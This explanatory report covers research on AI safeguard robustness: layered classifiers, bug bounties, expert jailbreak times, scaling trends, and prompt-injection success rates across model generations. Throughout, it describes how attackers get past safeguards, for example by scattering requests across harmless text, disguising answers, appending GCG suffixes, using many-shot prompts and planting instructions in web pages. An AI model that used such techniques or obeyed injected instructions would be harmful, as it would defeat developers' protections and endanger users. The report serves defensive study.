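Some deployed safeguards have become much harder to break. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one leading system and over seven hours to find one in another released six months later. But they found one in every system they had tested by the end of 2025. Most of the improvement has come from safeguards that companies run alongside their models, and it is concentrated at a few companies and in a few domains, especially biological weapons.

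### How layered safeguards work

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can use several safeguards to keep an attacker from getting a harmful answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a set of such safeguards for a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol.

The first obstacle is refusal training, which OpenAI also tests separately. This layer hasn't improved lately. In a test using the most serious kind of biology request, Sol avoided an unsafe answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But Sol wrongly refused only about 1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8%, which makes it more useful.

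Monitors then check the conversation. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and can block it. Sol also has classifiers that read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If these classifiers predict a harmful passage, the system pauses the answer until a separate check finishes. On deliberately difficult cases, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology violations and 80.6% of cybersecurity violations.

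OpenAI also watches accounts over time. If an account repeatedly sets off the monitors, automated systems and sometimes staff review it, and OpenAI may restrict or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI also reserves some sensitive help for security researchers and life-science organizations whose identity and purpose it has checked. This lets OpenAI set stricter limits for the public without turning away everyone who has a legitimate need, though it still monitors the approved users and blocks the most dangerous requests.

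One of OpenAI's own tests shows how much the outer layers matter. An automated search found a universal jailbreak for Sol. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under this jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks in early testing and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though this result applies only to that one attack.

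A second layer adds more protection when the two layers fail on different inputs. Suppose refusal training stops 80% of attacks and a classifier stops 95%. Only 1% of attacks get past both if their failures are unrelated, but 5% do if every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusal training. Attackers look for attacks that get past both layers, so OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely. Luo and Han tested 15 defenses against 19 known attacks and found that none was best in every case, which is another reason to combine defenses.

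Bans limit the number of tries. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, someone who can keep trying all day will probably succeed. If the company bans each account after 50 blocked requests, that attacker will use up about 20 accounts on average. That won't stop a well-funded group, but it makes the attack more expensive and gives the company more chances to notice it.

### Training classifiers from written rules

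Anthropic's safeguard classifiers are the best documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted and what is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are needed to teach the classifier not to block everything that sounds like chemistry.

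The researchers turn the rules into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, permitted and forbidden, and then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a further model invents new attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless conversations that contractors have written.

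They then train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this estimate passes a threshold. Apart from a term that keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, training minimizes

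$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}(y,\,p_t),$$

where T is the length of the answer, p_t the estimate after t tokens, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not. The penalty $\mathcal{L}$ grows as p_t moves away from y. During training, p_t gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high estimate ends the answer for good.

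### What attackers found in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying to break the safeguard, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

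None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but this was due to a software error that let the system keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

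Many of the partial successes exploited the automated grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got answers that earned points only because they were so long. The safeguards may therefore have held up better than the scores suggest.

Partial answers are less useful when a task has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model to argue that the classifiers could cut the value of a jailbreak by several orders of magnitude. But real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can fill some gaps from other sources.

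The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds that were absent from its training data. With only Claude's refusal training, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. A version that covered all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.7% of traffic.

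The large drop from 86% was measured against attacks fixed in advance. Anthropic also let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got answers to all eight. On the last two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

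The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, participants in the challenge found a universal jailbreak after about as many hours as participants in the bounty had spent without finding one.

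### The 2026 successor

In further testing by Anthropic, a practical version of the classifiers proved weaker than the prototype. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of this "last-generation" system, which took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them.

The system had checked inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. These tricks also make the model less capable. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while another cut it to 49%. Because the loss varied between tricks, the researchers worried that an attacker might find one that reduces capability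 even less.

Their remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic. Because the smaller classifier doesn't block anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations. The chatbot already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word can't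 stop an answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight, which works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In the next table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. A universal jailbreak is one that did so for all eight.

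| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 |

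The final system refused one ordinary request in 2,000 during a month's trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used 3.5% as much computation as the older classifiers. If those added about a quarter to the chatbot's computation, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add around 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one serious break, which took 30 hours to find. But at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious breaks, with a 12% chance of one or none. The final system could therefore be no more robust than the previous one, and the result could be due to chance. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between some of the tests.

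A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak isn't conclusive. The bounty for the system with two classifiers in sequence also turned up none, but experts working outside it later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also ran the tests of its own product, though its account is more credible because it published those failures.

### How long experts need

The time experts need to break a safeguard is probably the most useful single measure of its strength, because it still distinguishes between systems when all of them eventually fail. The comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute doesn't name the two systems, but both were leading models when they were released, between 2024 and 2025, and both tests dealt with biological misuse. The first system was broken with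 a jailbreak that was already public, while the second required a new one. Once jailbroken, both systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

Seven hours is not much for a determined expert, but the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It attributes the improvement to better refusal training, extra monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks. The testers also gain experience with every system they break, so the time they need should have fallen if safeguards had stayed the same.

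One pair of systems isn't enough to establish a trend, however. The time required depends on who does the testing and on luck, and the institute has access that the public lacks, sometimes including unreleased models. Its hours also can't be compared directly with those in Anthropic's bounty, where participants varied widely in skill and reported their own time.

The institute's later results are mostly about cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps.

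### What FAR.AI's leaderboard measured

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four models across five domains of misuse. Under the three-quarters threshold described earlier, finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of over $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that a jailbreak in Grok's weakest domain cost $24.

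Breaking the weaker models didn't take much skill. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model, which produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Expert-guided attacks produced the other 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The random attacks also give a rough idea of how strong the two better models are. If 0.3% or more of all such combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of 1,000 would have had at least a 95% chance of including one.

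The dollar figures are less meaningful than the ranking. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the expert labor needed to build it. The study also didn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on the two other models.

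FAR.AI attributes their success to several independent layers that an attack would have to beat all at once. It also published a minimum standard that asks developers to withstand only attacks that are public and that other leading developers already block.

### Why experts still broke GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI reports that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem, since these findings reflect badly on it.

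FAR.AI's result three weeks after the launch doesn't contradict the institute's, because the institute's experts looked for new attacks while FAR.AI tried only known techniques. FAR.AI also left out more resource-intensive attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so passing its test shows only a minimum level of robustness.

They also had far more information than an ordinary user. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policies, the monitor's written reasoning and immediate reports of how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. They could see which layer had blocked an attack and why, change the relevant part and try again, whereas an outsider usually learns only that the attack failed. "Within hours" is therefore not an estimate of how long a criminal would need, although a criminal could spend weeks trying.

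By launch, OpenAI had also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute had found, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI thinks any model will likely have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. By that standard, GPT-5.6 is much better protected than Grok 4.5, whose jailbreaks cost less than a restaurant meal for two. It is still far less robust than a cryptographer would demand.

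The two results still can't be compared on a common scale. GovAI, a research organization, points out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests their safeguards block.

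### Where the protection stops

Developers have concentrated on the misuse they fear most, and a classifier trained on rules about weapons does not stop fraud or harassment. The UK AI Security Institute found that a model was often much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of request than for biological misuse, and that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Requests about biological weapons are also easier to police, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make one. In cybersecurity, someone trying to repair a program and someone trying to break into it may both start by asking where its flaws are. OpenAI's monitors caught a smaller share of cybersecurity violations than of biology violations, and the jailbreak that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension also concerned software flaws. OpenAI says its new safeguards for Sol block about ten times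 as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as before, but admits that they hinder legitimate users.

Differences between developers' safeguards weaken the protection further, since someone whose request fails on Claude can try Grok. Stronger safeguards still help if the better-protected model is the only one capable of the task. Once a poorly protected model can do it too, their main effect is to make the attacker switch models.

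Models with published weights are the hardest to protect. Anyone can download one and run it without the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no account to ban. Simple, inexpensive techniques can also remove the refusal training. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies people already have. A company that keeps its weights private can create a smaller version of the same problem by letting customers retrain its model or use it without some of the monitors.

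Developers could keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The institute cites early evidence that this can remove some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it is still unclear how precisely it works in practice.

The institute estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on a leading model can therefore delay easy access to a new dangerous ability for perhaps that long, or for less time if another company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In cybersecurity, defenders could use the delay to find and fix software flaws with the leading model before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. A few months would help much less against a biological threat if the response requires a new vaccine or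 better ventilation in public buildings.

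## Does greater capability make a model more robust?

Greater capability makes it easier to build a robust model, but it doesn't make a model robust by itself. Without defensive training, larger models resist attacks better than smaller ones only on some tasks, though they gain more from each round of that training. Letting a model think for longer also helps it follow clear rules under attack. But newer models can read long documents, look at images and operate software, and each of these abilities has given attackers a new target. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection in a programming test, but when it was controlling a computer screen, most attacks worked with enough attempts.

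### Size without defensive training

For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers that sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. Their main attack was GCG, which adds a few tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly swaps them for others that increase the model's error.

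The effect of size depended on the task. When Pythia models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When the task was to detect spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but Howe and colleagues think this is because those models had already been through safety training.

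In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. For GCG, the computation needed rose 20-fold between the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For an attack that tries stock jailbreak templates at random, it rose only 2.8-fold, and with ten tries the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model.

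Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the compute needed to run a larger model. GCG runs the target model on more than a hundred candidate texts at every step, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times larger. The number of steps needed therefore rose by only about a third. Attackers can also use less compute by optimizing the text on a small model. Text optimized on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked on 15% of requests to a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

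### How much defensive training helps

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers adversarially, adding 200 newly attacked texts in each round. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total computation because each round required more.

Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed. After training against attack text added at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the text 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved less. No model was reliably robust to attack text at the beginning.

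To compare attack with defense, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender spends on adversarial training. For each model size, the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}.$$

If s were 1, the attack success rate would stay the same when both sides doubled their spending. But s was below 1 for every size, so attackers gain when both sides scale up their spending equally. With s = 0.5, for example, a defender who spends four times as much only doubles what the attacker must spend to keep the same success rate.

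The curves shift in the defender's favor as models grow, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. But the comparison is also somewhat unfair to defenders, who train the model once, while the attacker in this experiment has to run the attack again for every text. In one spam test, training used only about ten times as much compute as attacking a single text, and it cut the attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

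Training that makes a model more capable can also undo some of its defenses. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of training. The template attack succeeded on every request to the original model and on 50% after the model had learned from example answers. The rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so comparing models only by size would miss these changes.

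### Longer thinking

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the robustness of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage controlled by an attacker, who might want it to answer 42 instead. The attacker succeeded more often with a longer passage or more attempts, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, letting the model think for long enough pushed the attacker's success rate towards zero. The results were similar when the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

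Thinking helped much less with harmful requests. An automated attacker allowed 25 attempts usually succeeded after a few, however long the model thought. It often reworded a request until the harmful purpose was gone, so the answer may not have broken any rule. Forty human red-teamers, however, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five thinking levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

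Howe and colleagues measured both the attacker's and the defender's effort in computation, but Zaremba and colleagues measured only the defender's that way. They measured the attacker's in tokens, attempts or optimization steps. Their results therefore show that thinking helps the defender, but not whether it uses less computation than the attacker needs to overcome it.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) got similar results with twelve open models. When they raised the thinking limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one 32-billion-parameter model ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

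The benefit can disappear if the attacker can read the model's reasoning. Suppose each token has a probability p of revealing something harmful. The chance that this happens at least once in L tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each reasoning token has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing injected content, the chance that some appears is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. This matters if the attacker wants a secret that appears in the reasoning, but less if the attacker needs the model to act on an instruction that it rejects in the end.

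Reasoning alone is a weaker defense against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, note that images altered to fool a different model also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and that extra reasoning only reduced this to 39%. They argue that a model can't apply a safety rule to an input it has misread. In their own test, they instructed three image-reading models to ignore any text in an image, while an attacker altered the image to make the model repeat that text. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most adversarial training, but the attack still worked on the model with none. For images, at least, reasoning seems to add to adversarial training and can't replace it.

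### Do more capable models do better on robustness tests?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a general relationship between capability and safety. They were concerned that if a safety test mostly tracks capability, a company can present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and rescaled each test's scores to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which served as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

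Scores on some older robustness tests rose with capability. The correlation was 65.5% for a test that alters text with typos and rewording, and 97.9% for a collection of unaltered but confusing photographs. For jailbreaks it was slightly negative, at −31.4% for prompts written by people, −42.8% for prompts written by another language model, and −28.4% for GCG. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, so the more capable models were, if anything, easier to jailbreak. But with only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 39% in either direction could easily be due to chance, and only the one for prompts written by another language model is stronger than that.

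Newer models seem to follow a different pattern. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, attacked 29 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, and found that the more capable ones were generally harder to jailbreak. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability would suggest. *Safetywashing* also included early Llama models, which may help explain why it found the opposite, though nobody seems to have tested this. Panfilov and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* as agreeing with them, but they appear to have misread the sign of its correlations.

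### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues used language models as both attackers and targets. They removed the refusal training from 22 open models, had them write jailbreaks, and tested over 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attack allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

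They measured capability by the share of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and for a typical target the attack success rate p follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

When the attacker and target models are equally capable, the gap is zero and the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. Panfilov and colleagues assign a human attacker a score of 89.8% on the test. The formula predicts that this person would succeed on about 64% of requests to a model that scores 80%, but on 11% of requests to one that scores 95%. They predict that human red-teamers will gradually become less effective.

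The formula is at best a rough guide to how human attackers would do. The strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well someone can manipulate a chatbot. The attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in subjects such as psychology than to their scores in the sciences. People also learn from one success and reuse the trick on other requests. In 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, though they had help that an ordinary attacker lacks.

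The gap also changes after a model's release, because the model stays the same while attackers get access to better ones. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

### New abilities and new attacks

Models that can read very long inputs are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Howe and colleagues cite 2024 work in which the attack became more effective as the prompt grew longer, but they say it is unclear whether the extra examples or the longer inputs are responsible. The o1 models resisted such attacks fairly well. Zaremba and colleagues measured attack success rates below 5% on ordinary harmful requests and up to 25% when the requests were in the past tense.

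Sometimes an attack works only if the model is capable enough. In one arithmetic test of o1-mini, the attacker's examples all gave seven times the correct answer. The attack failed when the model had almost no time to think, probably because it couldn't follow the pattern. With a little more time, the model followed the pattern and the attack worked. With even more time, it ignored the pattern.

When chatbots began accepting images, they became vulnerable to the kind of attack that researchers had studied on image classifiers for a decade. Pictures altered to fool Bard, an early Google chatbot, also fooled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. The attacker didn't need access to GPT-4V to make these pictures.

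Tools are probably the most serious addition, because a model that can act may do damage without its user noticing. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which instructions in a public message made Slack's AI assistant reveal confidential data from private channels. Some newer models use tools while they are still reasoning. Wu and colleagues note that these models may act on an injected instruction before giving a final answer, so hiding the reasoning from the attacker doesn't remove the danger.

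Attackers can target even a model's ability to think longer. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which left it more vulnerable, though o1-preview was much less affected. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

### Prompt injection across model generations

Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, show whether newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic provides the most detailed record. According to VentureBeat, its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four settings and included results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for one setting, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

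The table combines figures from Anthropic's cards, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Only the last two rows use the same test.

| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
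| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, later test | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, later test | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

When the model was controlling a screen, safeguards lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still very high. Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each were independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. The model evidently resists the attack in some test cases however often the attacker tries.

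Greater capability is unlikely to fully explain the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. On the same test, Schneier on Security reports 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark did better than both, at 16.5%. Within a family, the stronger model tended to be more robust. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 had a rate of 5.9%, and the other GPT-5.6 models did worse than Sol. Differences between developers were much larger, which suggests that training and safeguards matter more than general ability. An independent test would be more convincing, because the figures come from Anthropic and its own model came first.

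Newer models aren't more robust to every kind of attack. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but is slightly more vulnerable to harmful system prompts (the instructions a company gives the model before a user's conversation) and to attackers who write the beginning of its answer.

The largest change is in browser use. Attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time without safeguards, while The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The Opus 5 result is for the model in Anthropic's own software, so it may include safeguards that the Opus 4.8 figure excludes. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, which is high for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day.

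Greater capability has therefore helped make models more robust, but robustness has not kept pace with it. If developers had kept asking models to do only what chatbots did in 2023, today's models would probably be much harder to attack than those were. Instead, developers have used much of the added capability to give models riskier work, such as reading strangers' emails and operating a computer, where even rare failures can cause serious harm.

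## Why does the attacker have an advantage in machine-learning security?

An attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to stop all of them. This gives the attacker a large advantage when trying again takes little effort, and it will remain true as long as attackers can keep trying. Most of the other explanations concern how current models learn. Researchers have proved several limits on robustness, but mainly for artificial data, specially built models or perfect guarantees, so a system could still be robust enough in practice. The proofs also don't cover most of what a company can do when it runs its own model, such as banning users and fixing flaws.

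### One flaw against all flaws

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. To keep that chance to 1% over 10,000 attempts, the safeguard can fail only about once in a million attempts. This follows from probability theory and applies to passwords as much as to chatbots, but it assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful.

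Correlation between attempts often helps the defender. Suppose the average success rate is still 0.1%, but one request in ten has a 1% rate and the other nine never work. After 1,000 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded on the one weak request and failed on the rest, so the average chance of success is 10% instead of 63%. The prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.5 follow this pattern.

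Attackers benefit from sharing what they find. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a jailbreak and don't share it, on average one of them will have one. If anyone who finds a jailbreak publishes it, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 will have one. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next.

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can follow the gradient towards an error instead of relying on luck. This doesn't explain why a small change to the image is nearly always enough to cause one.

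### How close errors lie in high dimensions

One answer comes from geometry. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which a network must tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A small network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from their starting points, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

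Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness doesn't depend on the type of model. For any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is now the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from randomized smoothing. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this comes to about 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about two in a million.

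Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever you draw the equator. So even if a classifier's errors form a single compact patch around one pole, a patch that covers 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator, and so is close to most other points.

This has been proved for the spheres but only conjectured for photographs, and the evidence from handwritten digits is mixed. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry therefore does not rule out a network that is about five times as robust but no more accurate.

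The theorem also doesn't restrict a classifier that makes no errors. A simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues designed for the spheres learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. With a million examples it still made no mistakes in testing, but more than half of its 500 key coefficients were wrong. When the researchers trained it further from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a robust classifier for the spheres.

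### The extra data that robustness needs

The simpler network's trouble with a million examples suggests that robust learning may need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple case. Their two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points with opposite centers in d dimensions. They set the spread of the clouds so that a classifier can reach 99% ordinary accuracy after seeing a single example. If an attacker may move every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to

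$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. For images with 3,072 values, √d is about 55. No learning algorithm can avoid this requirement, even with unlimited computation.

The weights of a classifier trained on only one example are mostly noise. On an ordinary point, the errors from this noise largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose the direction of change in each coordinate so that they all add up, as in the linear example at the start. Training on more examples averages out the noise and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

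Real images show a similar effect. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network until it classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but its accuracy under attack was only 47% on new images. The later gains from synthetic images fit this explanation.

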